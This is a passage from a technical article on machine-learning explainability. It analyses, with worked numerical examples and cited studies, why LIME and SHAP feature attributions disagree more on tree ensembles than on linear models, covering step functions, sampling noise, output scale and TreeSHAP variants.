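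A wider neighbourhood gives a nonzero answer that depends on which thresholds it covers. If LIME draws a feature from a normal distribution centred on the instance, with standard deviation σ, and gives all rows equal weight, the fitted slope for an additive model approaches

slope = Σ (jump at threshold t) × (density of the normal distribution at t)

with the sum running over all the feature's thresholds. In the one-step example, this gives the following slopes, per unit of x:

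| Standard deviation σ | Slope at x = 0.55 or x = 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 |

The slope is almost zero when the neighbourhood is too narrow to reach the threshold, very large when the neighbourhood just reaches it, and smaller again as the neighbourhood widens. The slope is the same at 0.55 and 0.65 because both points are equally far from the threshold, but SHAP gives −2 at 0.55 and 8 at 0.65.

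By default, unbinned LIME draws its rows around the training mean and then weights them by closeness to the instance. The sampling distribution and the weights are both bell curves, so their product is one too. With ten features and a kernel width of 0.75√d, its standard deviation is 92% of the feature's own, and its centre is only 15% of the way from the mean to the instance. This neighbourhood covers most of the thresholds in the data, so the default settings avoid the problem of zero slopes. In the one-step example, the coefficient per standard deviation would be 2.7 at x = 0.55 and 2.8 at x = 0.65.

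The kernel width can change which features LIME ranks highest. Gaudel and colleagues ran LIME without binning on a random forest trained on wine data, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. At a width of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero. But nearly all the weight at that width fell on the instance itself, which would leave LIME with almost nothing to fit on any model, so the zeros aren't clear evidence about steps. Gaudel and colleagues' method fixes this by drawing rows close to the instance. As the neighbourhood shrinks, its coefficients approach the gradient on a smooth model but still approach zero on a forest.

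The other experiment, by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, included gradient-boosted trees. They generated data with eight features and used a known decision tree to divide it into six regions. In each region, the label depended on a different set of three features. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded the top three features each time.

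At the default sampling width, LIME mostly picked the features that divide the data into regions, and in some regions it missed the features that determine the label there. When Zhang, Song and colleagues made the sampling ten times narrower for one point, LIME found the three local features in the random forest. It also largely found them in the boosted model, although one of the dividing features still appeared.

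Both answers describe the model correctly, but at different scales. The experiment shows that changing the width of the neighbourhood can change LIME's top three features on a boosted model, and SHAP has no corresponding width to set. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of steps, though, because data that follow different rules in different regions also contain strong interactions.

### Do hundreds of small trees smooth the steps?

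A boosted model rarely has just one large step per feature. Each tree adds only a fraction of its correction, so its jumps are small, and different trees can split at different thresholds. For example, a hundred steps of 0.1, spaced evenly between −1 and 1, rise from 0 to 10 and stay within 0.1 of a straight line. LIME's binning error is then about the same as it would be for that line.

However, boosting doesn't smooth out a real jump in the data. If the target jumps by 10 at 0.6, tree after tree will split there. With a learning rate of 0.1, each tree closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after 22 trees the model has a single jump of 9. This could easily happen with age, for example, if people become eligible for a benefit on a particular birthday. Whether steps matter in a boosted model therefore depends on the data as well as the number of trees.

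Some indirect evidence for smoothing comes from Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. They measured how well local surrogates fit several models at different kernel widths. The models included a random forest of 200 trees and naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose predicted probability changes smoothly with its inputs. One of the explainers was LEMON, a variant of LIME that draws its rows from a ball around the instance and fits a linear surrogate. The table gives the surrogate's typical error (root mean squared error) in predicted probability:

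| Kernel width | Wine, naive Bayes | Wine, forest | Diabetes, naive Bayes | Diabetes, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.088 |
| 4.0 | 0.282 | 0.120 | 0.348 | 0.096 |

At narrow widths, the linear surrogate fits the forest worse than it fits naive Bayes. We should expect this because a smooth curve looks straighter as we zoom in and a staircase doesn't. At wide widths, the surrogate fits the forest better, which is consistent with the steps averaging out. LIME's default widths are 2.7 for the wine data and 2.25 for the diabetes data, both in the wide range.

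But this comparison has a weakness, because a surrogate's error also depends on how much the model's output varies. Naive Bayes tends to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, which a linear surrogate can't follow over a wide range, so the forest could have the smaller error for that reason alone. A cleaner test would compare a boosted model with a smoothed copy of itself, made by averaging its predictions over small random shifts of the inputs.

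### An experiment that made the steps coarser

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of steps by changing one feature's steps without retraining the model. The model was a random forest of 200 trees, trained on 12 features from Adult Census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Before each person's data reached the forest, a filter replaced their age with the midpoint of an age bin. With three bins of equal width, the forest treated everyone younger than 41.3 as 29.2. Patel tested three, five and ten bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, for a total of six conditions.

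In every condition, Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times per person, with 1,500 sampled subsets and 40 background rows, and LIME five times, with 5,000 artificial rows. Patel switched off LIME's binning, which would have put age into bins even in the unfiltered condition.

Patel compared repeated runs on the unfiltered model to measure each explainer's "noise floor", the variation caused by random sampling alone. The median change in age's attribution was 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME, but the two are in different units. As a share of all attributions, LIME's age attribution varied about five times as much as SHAP's.

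The table shows how much the filter changed age's attribution, as a multiple of each explainer's noise floor. It also gives the median Spearman correlation between the feature rankings with and without the filter.

| Age bins | SHAP change | LIME change | SHAP ranking | LIME ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
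| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Repeat run, no filter | 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.944 |

The filter changed SHAP's attribution for age by more than its noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. When Patel measured attributions as shares of the total, LIME exceeded its floor in one. The filtered and unfiltered runs used the same random draws, while the repeat runs used different ones. If the ratio of the change to the noise floor is below 1, the filter changed LIME's attribution by less than a fresh run would, but it may still have had an effect.

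The rankings barely changed. With 12 features, a Spearman correlation of 0.993 corresponds to two neighbouring features swapping places, and 0.979 to one feature moving two places. The median overlap between the top-three lists was 1.00 in every condition. Rerunning LIME changed its rankings more than the filter did.

The model's predictions changed little too. The predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of people, and the AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 without the filter. Yet depending on the condition, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class but had a change in SHAP's age attribution larger than 95% of the changes between repeat runs. Someone who compares the sizes of SHAP attributions could therefore reach a different conclusion about age, even though the top three features would typically be the same.

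### Why SHAP moved more than LIME

Patel offers three possible reasons and says that the experiment can't separate them:

- SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so any change in the prediction has to show up in them. LIME's intercept can absorb such a change. In line with this, changes in SHAP's age attribution had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with changes in the prediction, compared with about 0.10 for LIME.
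- LIME fits a straight line to the original ages across several bins, which averages out the steps. For KernelSHAP, Patel proved that filtering the model's input is exactly the same as explaining the original forest with binned ages for both the person and the background rows.
- LIME's sampling noise may hide a real effect.

Noise seems the least convincing of these. The filtered and unfiltered runs used the same artificial rows, so much of the noise should cancel out, but LIME's changes were still tiny.

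The pattern fits better with LIME averaging over bins. Ages in Adult Census have a standard deviation of about 13.6 years. With 12 features and the default kernel width, LIME's effective neighbourhood has a standard deviation of about 12.7 years, so it covers several of the ten equal-width bins, each 7.3 years wide. LIME hardly responded to these ten bins and responded most to the three equal-width bins, which are 24.3 years wide. Patel suggests testing this by narrowing LIME's kernel. If averaging is the reason, the effect should appear once the neighbourhood is narrower than a bin.

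### How much the experiment says about rankings

Patel's results are evidence against a large effect of steps on rankings. If neither explainer's ranking changes much when the steps become coarser, the agreement between SHAP and LIME can't change much either.

But the experiment's design limited how large an effect it could find. It changed only one of 12 features, so even if age had dropped from first place to last while the others kept their order, the Spearman correlation would still have been 0.54. The forest's predictions were also already stepped, so Patel compared fine steps with coarse ones rather than a smooth model with a stepped one. A model in which every feature has a few large steps could behave differently.

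LIME's binning also matters. In the one-step example, LIME gets the sign wrong because a threshold falls inside one of its bins. Patel's main runs had no such bins, so they don't test this mechanism. They also used a random forest, whose steps could be finer or coarser than a boosted model's, depending on the data and settings.

### Surrogates that have steps of their own

If LIME differs from SHAP because a straight line fits steps badly, a surrogate with its own steps might bring the two closer. In the one-step example, a tree surrogate could split at exactly 0.6. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a software toolbox for checking models, similarly notes that a tree surrogate finds its own cut points and so doesn't need preset bins.

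Such surrogates often fit better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared three types of surrogate on eight tabular datasets: a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree. A neural decision tree is an ordinary tree whose sharp splits are replaced with gradual transitions, which are then adjusted to fit the model being explained. The average R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces, was 0.51 for the linear model, 0.60 for the ordinary tree and 0.75 for the neural tree.

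The improvement didn't hold on every dataset. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the neural tree and 0.51 for the ordinary tree. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets. On images of handwritten digits, their average cosine similarity between runs was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear surrogate.

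These results all come from explaining neural networks, so they don't show how well the surrogates handle a tree model's steps. Two other studies included tree models. *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (2019) reports that a tree surrogate fitted a random forest more faithfully than a linear one did. Shrestha and colleagues used a surrogate made of connected straight segments, again with rows drawn from a ball around the instance. For the random forest on the wine data, its error at LIME's default width was 0.065, compared with 0.124 for LEMON.

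These studies don't show that a better fit brings LIME closer to SHAP. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared their method only with other versions of LIME, and Shrestha and colleagues compared theirs with LIME and LEMON. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) leaves SHAP out of its measurements on the grounds that SHAP's surrogate is hard to separate from the data it generates.

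There is also no reason to expect agreement from a good fit alone. Suppose a tree surrogate reproduces the one-step model perfectly. We can turn that tree into an attribution for x in several ways:

| Way of reading the tree | At x = 0.55 | At x = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the instance | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction in squared error from the split | 16 | 16 |
| Shapley value | −2 | 8 |

All three describe the same perfect surrogate, and only the Shapley value matches SHAP. A better surrogate removes the error from fitting a line to a step function, but the explanation still depends on what we calculate from the surrogate.

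In *Local Interpretable Model Agnostic Shap Explanations for machine learning models*, Aditya and Pal (2022) combine LIME and SHAP by fitting a decision tree around the instance, as a tree-based LIME would, and then calculating that tree's Shapley values with TreeSHAP. They present the method as a faster alternative to KernelSHAP. On the one-step model, it would match SHAP exactly if the tree split at the threshold and its training rows had the same distribution as SHAP's background data. If the rows came only from near the instance, the method could give a different answer even with the correct split, because the Shapley values would compare the prediction with a local average rather than the overall average.

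## How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so their feature rankings can change between runs. KernelSHAP is noisier on boosted trees than on linear models, and so is LIME without binning. But default LIME, which bins features, is about as noisy on a linear model as on a tree model, and LIME and SHAP still disagree when both have plenty of samples. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason explanations agree less on trees.

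### Why a poor linear fit creates noise

Both explainers fit a linear surrogate to a sample of rows. The model always gives the same output for the same row, so the only randomness is in which rows the explainer draws. If the outputs are an exact linear function of the surrogate's inputs, any sample with enough different rows gives the same coefficients. Otherwise, the coefficients depend on the sample.

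For n rows with equal weights and unrelated inputs, the size of this effect is roughly

variance of βⱼ between runs ≈ (variance of the residuals) / (n × variance of zⱼ)

where a residual is the model's output minus the best linear fit. Doubling the residuals doubles the typical change between runs, and it takes four times as many rows to halve it again.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, derive a formula for the variance of the coefficients in LIME's weighted ridge regression, which is proportional to the variance of the residuals. They treat the residuals as random errors, which is only an approximation, because LIME's residuals come from the shape of the model. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, give a large-sample formula for KernelSHAP that also depends on the squared residuals but doesn't need this assumption. In a test with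 four features and 1,000 repeat runs, it predicted the noise accurately from as few as 256 sampled subsets.

### KernelSHAP's noise comes from interactions

KernelSHAP's regression fits a linear model exactly, and it does the same for any additive model if the background data stay fixed, because adding feature j to any subset changes the expected output by the same amount, hⱼ. Mayer and Wüthrich note that the values are then exact as soon as the sample contains enough different subsets to determine the regression. This includes boosted one-split trees explained in log-odds. KernelSHAP's sampling noise therefore comes from interactions between features, not from the steps in a tree.

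The earlier two-tree model, f = sign(x₁) + 1.5 · sign(x₂) · sign(x₃), shows how. When all three features are positive, the correct SHAP attributions are 1, 0.75 and 0.75. With three features, two subsets can be enough to determine the regression, because the attributions must also add up to 2.5:

| Subsets in the sample | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} and {x₂} | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| {x₁} and {x₃} | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
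| {x₂} and {x₃} | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For an additive model, all four rows would be identical.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two ways the SHAP library reduces this noise. The library evaluates every subset of a given size when the budget allows. By default, the budget is 2,048 subsets plus two per feature, so the library doesn't sample subsets when there are 11 or fewer features. It also uses paired sampling, which means that whenever it draws a subset, it adds the subset of all the other features. In the first row of the table, this would add {x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₃}, and the regression would then return exactly 1, 0.75 and 0.75.

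Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling is always exact if no interaction involves more than two features. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove more generally in *PolySHAP* that, with enough subsets, paired KernelSHAP gives the same attributions as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features. The remaining noise comes from the parts of interactions among three or more features that this larger regression can't fit. KernelSHAP should therefore have no subset noise on boosted trees of depth 2 explained in log-odds, but it can have some on deeper trees.

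Fumagalli and colleagues also measured the error on random forests, taking TreeSHAP's values as correct. Adding terms for three-feature interactions to the regression reduced the error on several datasets, including Adult. The improvement was smaller with 60 or more features, because the regression could include only a few of the possible terms. This fits the theory, but the experiment included no linear models.

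Interactions among some features can also make the attributions of other features noisy. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example in which two of five features have no interactions with the other three. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 random samples gave one of those two features an attribution of −0.859 instead of the correct −0.815.

A linear model has no subset noise, but it can have noise from the background data. If each run draws 40 new background rows, the background mean of a feature has a standard deviation of s/√40, where s is the feature's own standard deviation. In the earlier linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the SHAP attributions for x₁ and x₂ therefore have standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.27 across runs. Using the same background rows in every run removes this variation.

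### How quickly KernelSHAP settles

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census-income model. Nearly all of the error was variance between runs, with almost no bias, and the variance was inversely proportional to the number of sampled subsets. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of any attribution is below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. Because variance falls predictably with sample size, users can estimate how many more samples they need to reach that threshold.

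Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling and tested it on four datasets, with 100 predictions from each. The table shows how many times more samples KernelSHAP needed without it to reach the same accuracy:

| Dataset | Model | Samples needed without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | LightGBM | 12.7 times as many |
| Bank marketing | CatBoost | 7.4 times as many |
| German Credit | CatBoost | 13.7 times as many |
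| Breast-cancer subtypes | Logistic regression | 2.5 times as many |

Pairing helped much more on the three boosted models, as we would expect if they had more two-feature interactions. But these are ratios, so we can't tell from them which model was noisier before pairing. The datasets also differ, and the logistic regression used 100 genes as features. Its explanations were presumably noisy only because KernelSHAP was explaining probabilities. KernelSHAP's own regression would have fitted the log-odds exactly.

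### Default LIME is noisy on linear models too

Without binning, LIME recovers a linear model almost exactly, so every run gives nearly the same coefficients. With binning, the surrogate's inputs record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the instance's value. Values vary within that bin and even more across the other three bins. The surrogate can't reproduce that variation, so its coefficients differ more between runs.

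We can calculate the noise for two of the earlier examples, the linear model at (0.9, 0.3) and the two-tree model with all features positive. Their outputs have similar standard deviations, 2.1 and 1.8. The table gives the standard deviation of each attribution across runs of 5,000 rows each, assuming equal row weights for simplicity.

| Explainer | Linear model, x₁ | Linear model, x₂ | Two trees, x₁ | Two trees, x₂ |
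|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME without binning | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME, default | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.056 |

Without binning, all the noise is on the tree model. With default settings, the two models are about equally noisy.

This holds beyond the example. For a uniformly distributed feature, knowing whether a value is in the instance's bin explains 56% of the feature's variance if the instance is in an outer bin, but only 6% if it is in one of the two middle bins. On average, default LIME therefore leaves 69% of a linear model's variance unexplained. A tree model with the same total variance can't leave more than 100% unexplained, so its noise should be at most about √(100/69), or 1.2, times as large, assuming the residuals are similar in size across the artificial rows. Under default LIME, a linear surrogate's poor fit to trees therefore doesn't make their explanations much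 noisier than those of linear models, because the surrogate fits linear models badly too.

### A sample-size guarantee, and narrow kernels

Garreau and von Luxburg proved how many artificial rows are enough for LIME's coefficients to come within a distance ε of their large-sample values, with a probability of at least 1 − η. Their theorem takes the larger of two expressions, which with ordinary settings is

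n ≥ 2¹⁵ · C² · d⁷ · p⁸ · e^(2/ν²) · log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) · ε²)

C is a limit on the size of the model's output, d is the number of features, p is the number of bins per feature, ν is the kernel width and cᵈ is the average weight of a row. For a probability (C = 1) with ten features, four bins, a width of 0.75√d, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the theorem requires 3 × 10²⁰ rows. This guarantee is very pessimistic, so the formula is more useful for showing what makes the problem harder.

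A narrower kernel makes sampling noise much harder to reduce, because e^(2/ν²) grows and c shrinks. Most rows then have almost no weight, and the fit depends on the few that share nearly all of the instance's bins. With ten features and four bins each, only about one row in a million shares them all.

A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted rows that would give an average of the same precision. It equals n times the squared average weight, divided by the average squared weight. For ten features and 5,000 rows:

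| Kernel width | Rows the theorem requires, relative to the default | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 1 | 4,920 |
| 1 | 400,000 | 2,830 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 3 |

LIME's weights leave the effective sample size almost unchanged at the default kernel width, but at a width of 0.5 they reduce it from 5,000 rows to about three. Garreau and von Luxburg also warn that the ridge penalty starts to matter at small widths, where it pulls the coefficients towards zero.

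None of this explains a gap between model types. The only property of the model in the formula is C, so the guarantee is the same for a linear model and a boosted one with equally large outputs. The formula doesn't include residuals because the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

### What repeat-run studies have found

Several studies have run LIME repeatedly on the same prediction. *Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation* (2021; unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' similarly named method) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a 500-tree random forest trained on data from breast-cancer patients. Only three features appeared consistently in the explanations, and the rest varied considerably. The paper also shows that LASSO, a regression method that LIME can use to choose features, can be unstable even with a simple linear model.

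Visani and colleagues propose two measures of stability. The variables stability index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If every pair of runs shares four of its five features, the index is 80%. The coefficients stability index compares the coefficients using confidence intervals. *BayLIME* (2020) instead uses Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). According to the same paper, querying the model fewer times, a common way to speed up LIME, makes the explanations less consistent.

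These results show that LIME can be unstable, but none of them compares boosted trees with a linear model on the same data. Kim's finding that LIME was less stable than SHAP compares explainers, not models.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on 32 datasets, then explained the same instances from each with LIME and KernelSHAP. These models were suitable for a comparison by model type, but the researchers grouped the results by how accurately the models predicted.

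One study measured how much each explanation changed after small changes to the input. KernelSHAP's average score was between 0.89 and 1.46 across the accuracy groups, compared with 0.12 to 0.45 for LIME, where lower means more stable. Some of KernelSHAP's apparent sensitivity could be sampling noise, because each explanation used only 200 samples and the datasets had 93 features on average. The study doesn't report how much explanations varied between runs on the same input.

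### Near-ties turn small noise into different rankings

Whether noise changes a ranking depends on how far apart the attributions are. Suppose each attribution varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The chance that a run puts two features in the wrong order is then:

| True gap between the two attributions | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 4% |
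| 0.02 | 24% |
| 0.005 | 43% |

A swap affects top-k measures most when it happens at the cut-off. If the third and fourth of ten features trade places, top-3 overlap falls from 1 to 0.67, while the Spearman correlation falls only to 0.99.

Covert and Lee's stopping rule can still leave enough sampling noise to swap features with similar attributions, because it compares the noise with the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If that gap is 1, the rule allows each attribution a standard deviation of 0.01. Two features whose attributions differ by 0.01 could then be ranked in the wrong order in 24% of runs.

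In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test the order of the features directly. Their method uses the estimated noise of each attribution to check whether the top feature really ranks above all the others. If it does, the method checks the second feature, and so on, stopping at the first position it can't confirm. They also propose algorithms that keep sampling until the top k features are correct with a chosen probability.

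An explainer's settings can also create exact ties. Patel turned off KernelSHAP's default feature selection because it can set several attributions to zero, which ties those features in any ranking.

Near-ties are probably more common on boosted trees, for two reasons. A boosted model may ignore many features, which LIME then ranks by noise alone. LIME also shrinks the attributions of features that work mainly through interactions. If we add seven unused features to the two-tree model, default LIME's large-sample attribution for x₂ is 0.045. The noise in each attribution is about 0.056, so a given unused feature would rank above x₂ in about 41% of runs. SHAP gives x₂ an attribution of 0.75 and each unused feature zero.

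A linear model with many small weights can have as many near-ties in feature importance as a boosted model, and a boosted model that relies on a few strong features can have clear gaps at the top of the ranking. Visani and colleagues show a LIME explanation of a boosted credit-risk model with 100 features in which almost all the features look equally important. They attribute this to the kernel, which can't distinguish near rows from distant ones when there are so many features. That problem would affect a linear model too. Without a count of near-ties for both types of model on the same data, we can't tell which has more.

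### Could noise be the main cause?

Sampling noise doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the attributions had nearly stopped changing, and the explainers still disagreed substantially. In the fraud study by Jesus and colleagues, LIME shared only 41% of its top six features with TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample feature subsets. Noise in LIME could have lowered that figure, but it can't explain why TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also differed.

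We can also estimate how much noise would be necessary. If the noise in two explainers is independent, the correlation between their results is approximately

observed correlation ≈ correlation without noise × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between repeat runs of each explainer. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations under standard assumptions and only a rough guide for rankings. In Patel's experiment on a random forest, repeat runs had median Spearman correlations of 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. Noise of that size would reduce a perfect correlation between the two explainers only to about 0.97.

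In the bond-default study by Zhang, Chen and Tian, the correlation between LIME's and SHAP's rankings was 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.07 for XGBoost. If the correlation without noise were 0.80 for both models, and only LIME were noisy, then rankings from repeat runs of LIME on XGBoost would have to be almost unrelated, with a correlation of (0.07/0.80)², or less than 0.01. Leaving out the audit opinion raises the correlation between LIME and SHAP on XGBoost to 0.30, but the correlation between repeat runs of LIME would still have to be as low as about 0.14.

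Noise on that scale is especially unlikely here because the rankings use attributions averaged over about 1,300 issuers. If LIME drew new rows for each issuer, averaging would have made the noise about 36 times smaller. Something systematic must explain most of that gap.

Noise could matter more in studies that compare rankings for single predictions, use small samples or have many features. A study that runs KernelSHAP with few sampled feature subsets on both types of model could also find a gap in agreement caused partly by noise, because the sampling would add noise only for the trees, which have interactions.

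### Measuring the noise floor

Patel's noise floor, the variation between repeat runs on an unchanged model, can also help separate noise from systematic disagreement between explainers. We can adapt the method to compare LIME with SHAP:

1. Fix the model, the instances, the background data and all settings.
2. Run LIME several times on each instance with different random seeds, and measure the agreement between runs.
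3. Do the same for KernelSHAP. TreeSHAP needs only one run, because repeat runs match exactly.
4. Measure the agreement between LIME and SHAP on the same instances, using the same measure.
5. Repeat all of this for the linear model and the boosted trees, trained on the same data.

Suppose repeat runs of LIME on the boosted trees correlate at 0.81, and LIME and TreeSHAP correlate at 0.60. If the two methods agreed perfectly apart from noise, we would expect a correlation of about √0.81, or 0.90. Dividing 0.60 by 0.90 gives an estimated noise-free correlation of 0.67, so noise would explain only a small part of the disagreement.

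The seeds must differ between runs, because two runs with the same seed match perfectly and make the explainer look free of noise. Repeating the comparison with four times as many artificial rows is also useful, because it should halve LIME's noise. If LIME's runs then agree more with each other but no more with SHAP, the remaining disagreement isn't noise.

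## How do mismatched settings and correlated features add to the disagreement?

Comparisons of LIME and SHAP often use settings that make the two methods explain different outputs or compare the instance with different reference rows. Some of these mismatches affect linear models as much as boosted trees, but two problems affect trees more. TreeSHAP has a way of averaging over absent features that doesn't exist for linear models, and LIME and SHAP both feed the model unrealistic inputs, which affect trees less predictably. None of the studies discussed here measures how much either problem adds to the gap on real data.

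### Log-odds or probabilities

A boosted classifier adds up its trees' outputs in log-odds, then converts the total into a probability. TreeExplainer, which runs TreeSHAP in the SHAP package, explains the log-odds of XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers by default. shapiq, another library for Shapley values, also uses the log-odds for both. But LIME expects a function that returns probabilities.

The earlier example, in which log-odds start at −4 and two features can each add 2, showed that the logistic curve creates interactions even in a logistic regression. Suppose each feature is present in half the population, independently of the other, and we use SHAP to explain the prediction for someone who has both. In log-odds, SHAP gives each feature 1, and there is no interaction. In probabilities, the prediction is 50% and the average is 18.9%. Of the 31.1 percentage point difference, each feature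 contributes about 12 on its own and their interaction contributes about 7.

The size of the interaction depends on where the predictions lie on the logistic curve. If the log-odds start at −1 and each feature adds 1, the probability is 26.9% with neither feature, 50% with either one and 73.1% with both. Each feature adds 23.1 percentage points whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero.

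Changing the output scale can also change how features rank. SHAP's notebook *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* explains a model whose log-odds rise by 1 when feature A is above 0 and by 100 in the rare cases where feature B is above 1.5. For an instance below both thresholds, KernelSHAP attributes −0.506 to A and −6.0 to B in log-odds, but −0.113 to A and −0.027 to B in probabilities. B's 100 units have little effect on the probability scale because a probability can't go above 1.

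An effect much less extreme than 100 is enough. Suppose the log-odds are A + 4B, where A and B are independent yes/no features. Half of people have A, 15% have B, and we explain the prediction for someone with neither.

| Explainer and scale | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, log-odds | −0.50 | −0.60 | B |
| SHAP, probability | −0.11 | −0.06 | A |
| LIME, log-odds | −1.00 | −4.00 | B |
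| LIME, probability | −0.21 | −0.40 | B |

The numbers would be the same whether this model were a logistic regression or a pair of boosted one-split trees, so the scale problem isn't specific to trees.

The table also shows that fixing one mismatch can make agreement worse. LIME on probabilities and SHAP on log-odds both rank B first, but SHAP on probabilities ranks A first, so the explainers disagree when both use probabilities. This happens because they also make different comparisons. For a categorical feature, LIME compares people who share the instance's value with people who don't. SHAP compares the instance with the average person, who is unlikely to have B either, so it attributes little to the absence of a rare feature. This difference can reverse the ranking on a linear model even when both explainers use log-odds. If only 10% of people had B, SHAP would give −0.5 to A and −0.4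 to B, while LIME would still give −1 and −4.

The version of SHAP a study uses mostly determines whether the scale mismatch widens the gap between trees and linear models. KernelSHAP explains any function the user supplies, including the probability function that LIME gets. A study that used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and KernelSHAP for logistic regression could easily have mismatched scales for the trees alone. If it instead used the linear formula wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ) for logistic regression, both models would have the mismatch, because that formula works in log-odds.

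TreeExplainer explains the probabilities of scikit-learn's random forests, so default settings could also make LIME and SHAP agree less on boosted trees than on random forests, even if the models don't differ in any relevant way. Krishna and colleagues avoided this by using KernelSHAP for both types of model.

The effect of changing scale also depends on how extreme the model's predictions are. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. If boosted trees make more extreme predictions than a logistic regression on the same data, switching between log-odds and probability will distort their attributions more. Models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, normally have only one output scale, so this problem doesn't arise.

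### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeExplainer handles absent features in one of two ways, depending on what the user supplies. If given background rows, it uses the interventional version, which draws absent values from those rows (the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000). If given only the model, it uses the path-dependent version described earlier, which relies on the tree's own training counts. This automatic choice dates from version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The tree explainer in shapiq also defaults to the path-dependent version.

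The two settings are linked because TreeExplainer can explain probabilities only in the interventional version. A user who passes in only an XGBoost classifier therefore gets path-dependent attributions in log-odds, and both settings differ from LIME's.

This example shows how much the two versions can differ. Suppose 40% of people have both A and B, 40% have neither, 10% have only A, and 10% have only B. One tree tests A first, then tests B for people who have A. It predicts 10 for people with both and 0 for everyone else. A second tree adds 8 for people with C. Half of people have C, independently of A and B. We explain the prediction for someone with all three.

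Both versions give the first tree an average output of 4 overall and 5 when only B is known. When only A is known, the path-dependent version gives 8 because it follows the A branch, where 80% of the training rows have B. The interventional version gives 5 because it takes B from the whole population, where 50% have it.

| Explainer | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | A |
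| TreeSHAP, interventional | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| LIME, default | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8 | C |

LIME agrees with the interventional version here, because neither lets the value of A affect the draw for B.

The path-dependent result also depends on the order of the splits. If the first tree tested B before A, it would make the same predictions for everyone, but A would get 1.5 and B 4.5. Only the interventional version of TreeSHAP always gives the same attributions to two models that compute the same function, although Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP among the methods that do so without distinguishing the two versions.

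The path-dependent and interventional versions of SHAP can differ even when features don't interact. Suppose a two-level tree predicts how many of the features A and B a person has, so its output is A + B. With the same population, for a person with both features, the path-dependent version attributes 0.65 to the feature the tree tests first and 0.35 to the other, while the interventional version attributes 0.5 to each. A linear model that computes A + B has no branches and therefore no path-dependent version, so its SHAP attributions would also be 0.5 each. Mismatched settings can therefore make LIME and SHAP disagree about a boosted model that is effectively linear.

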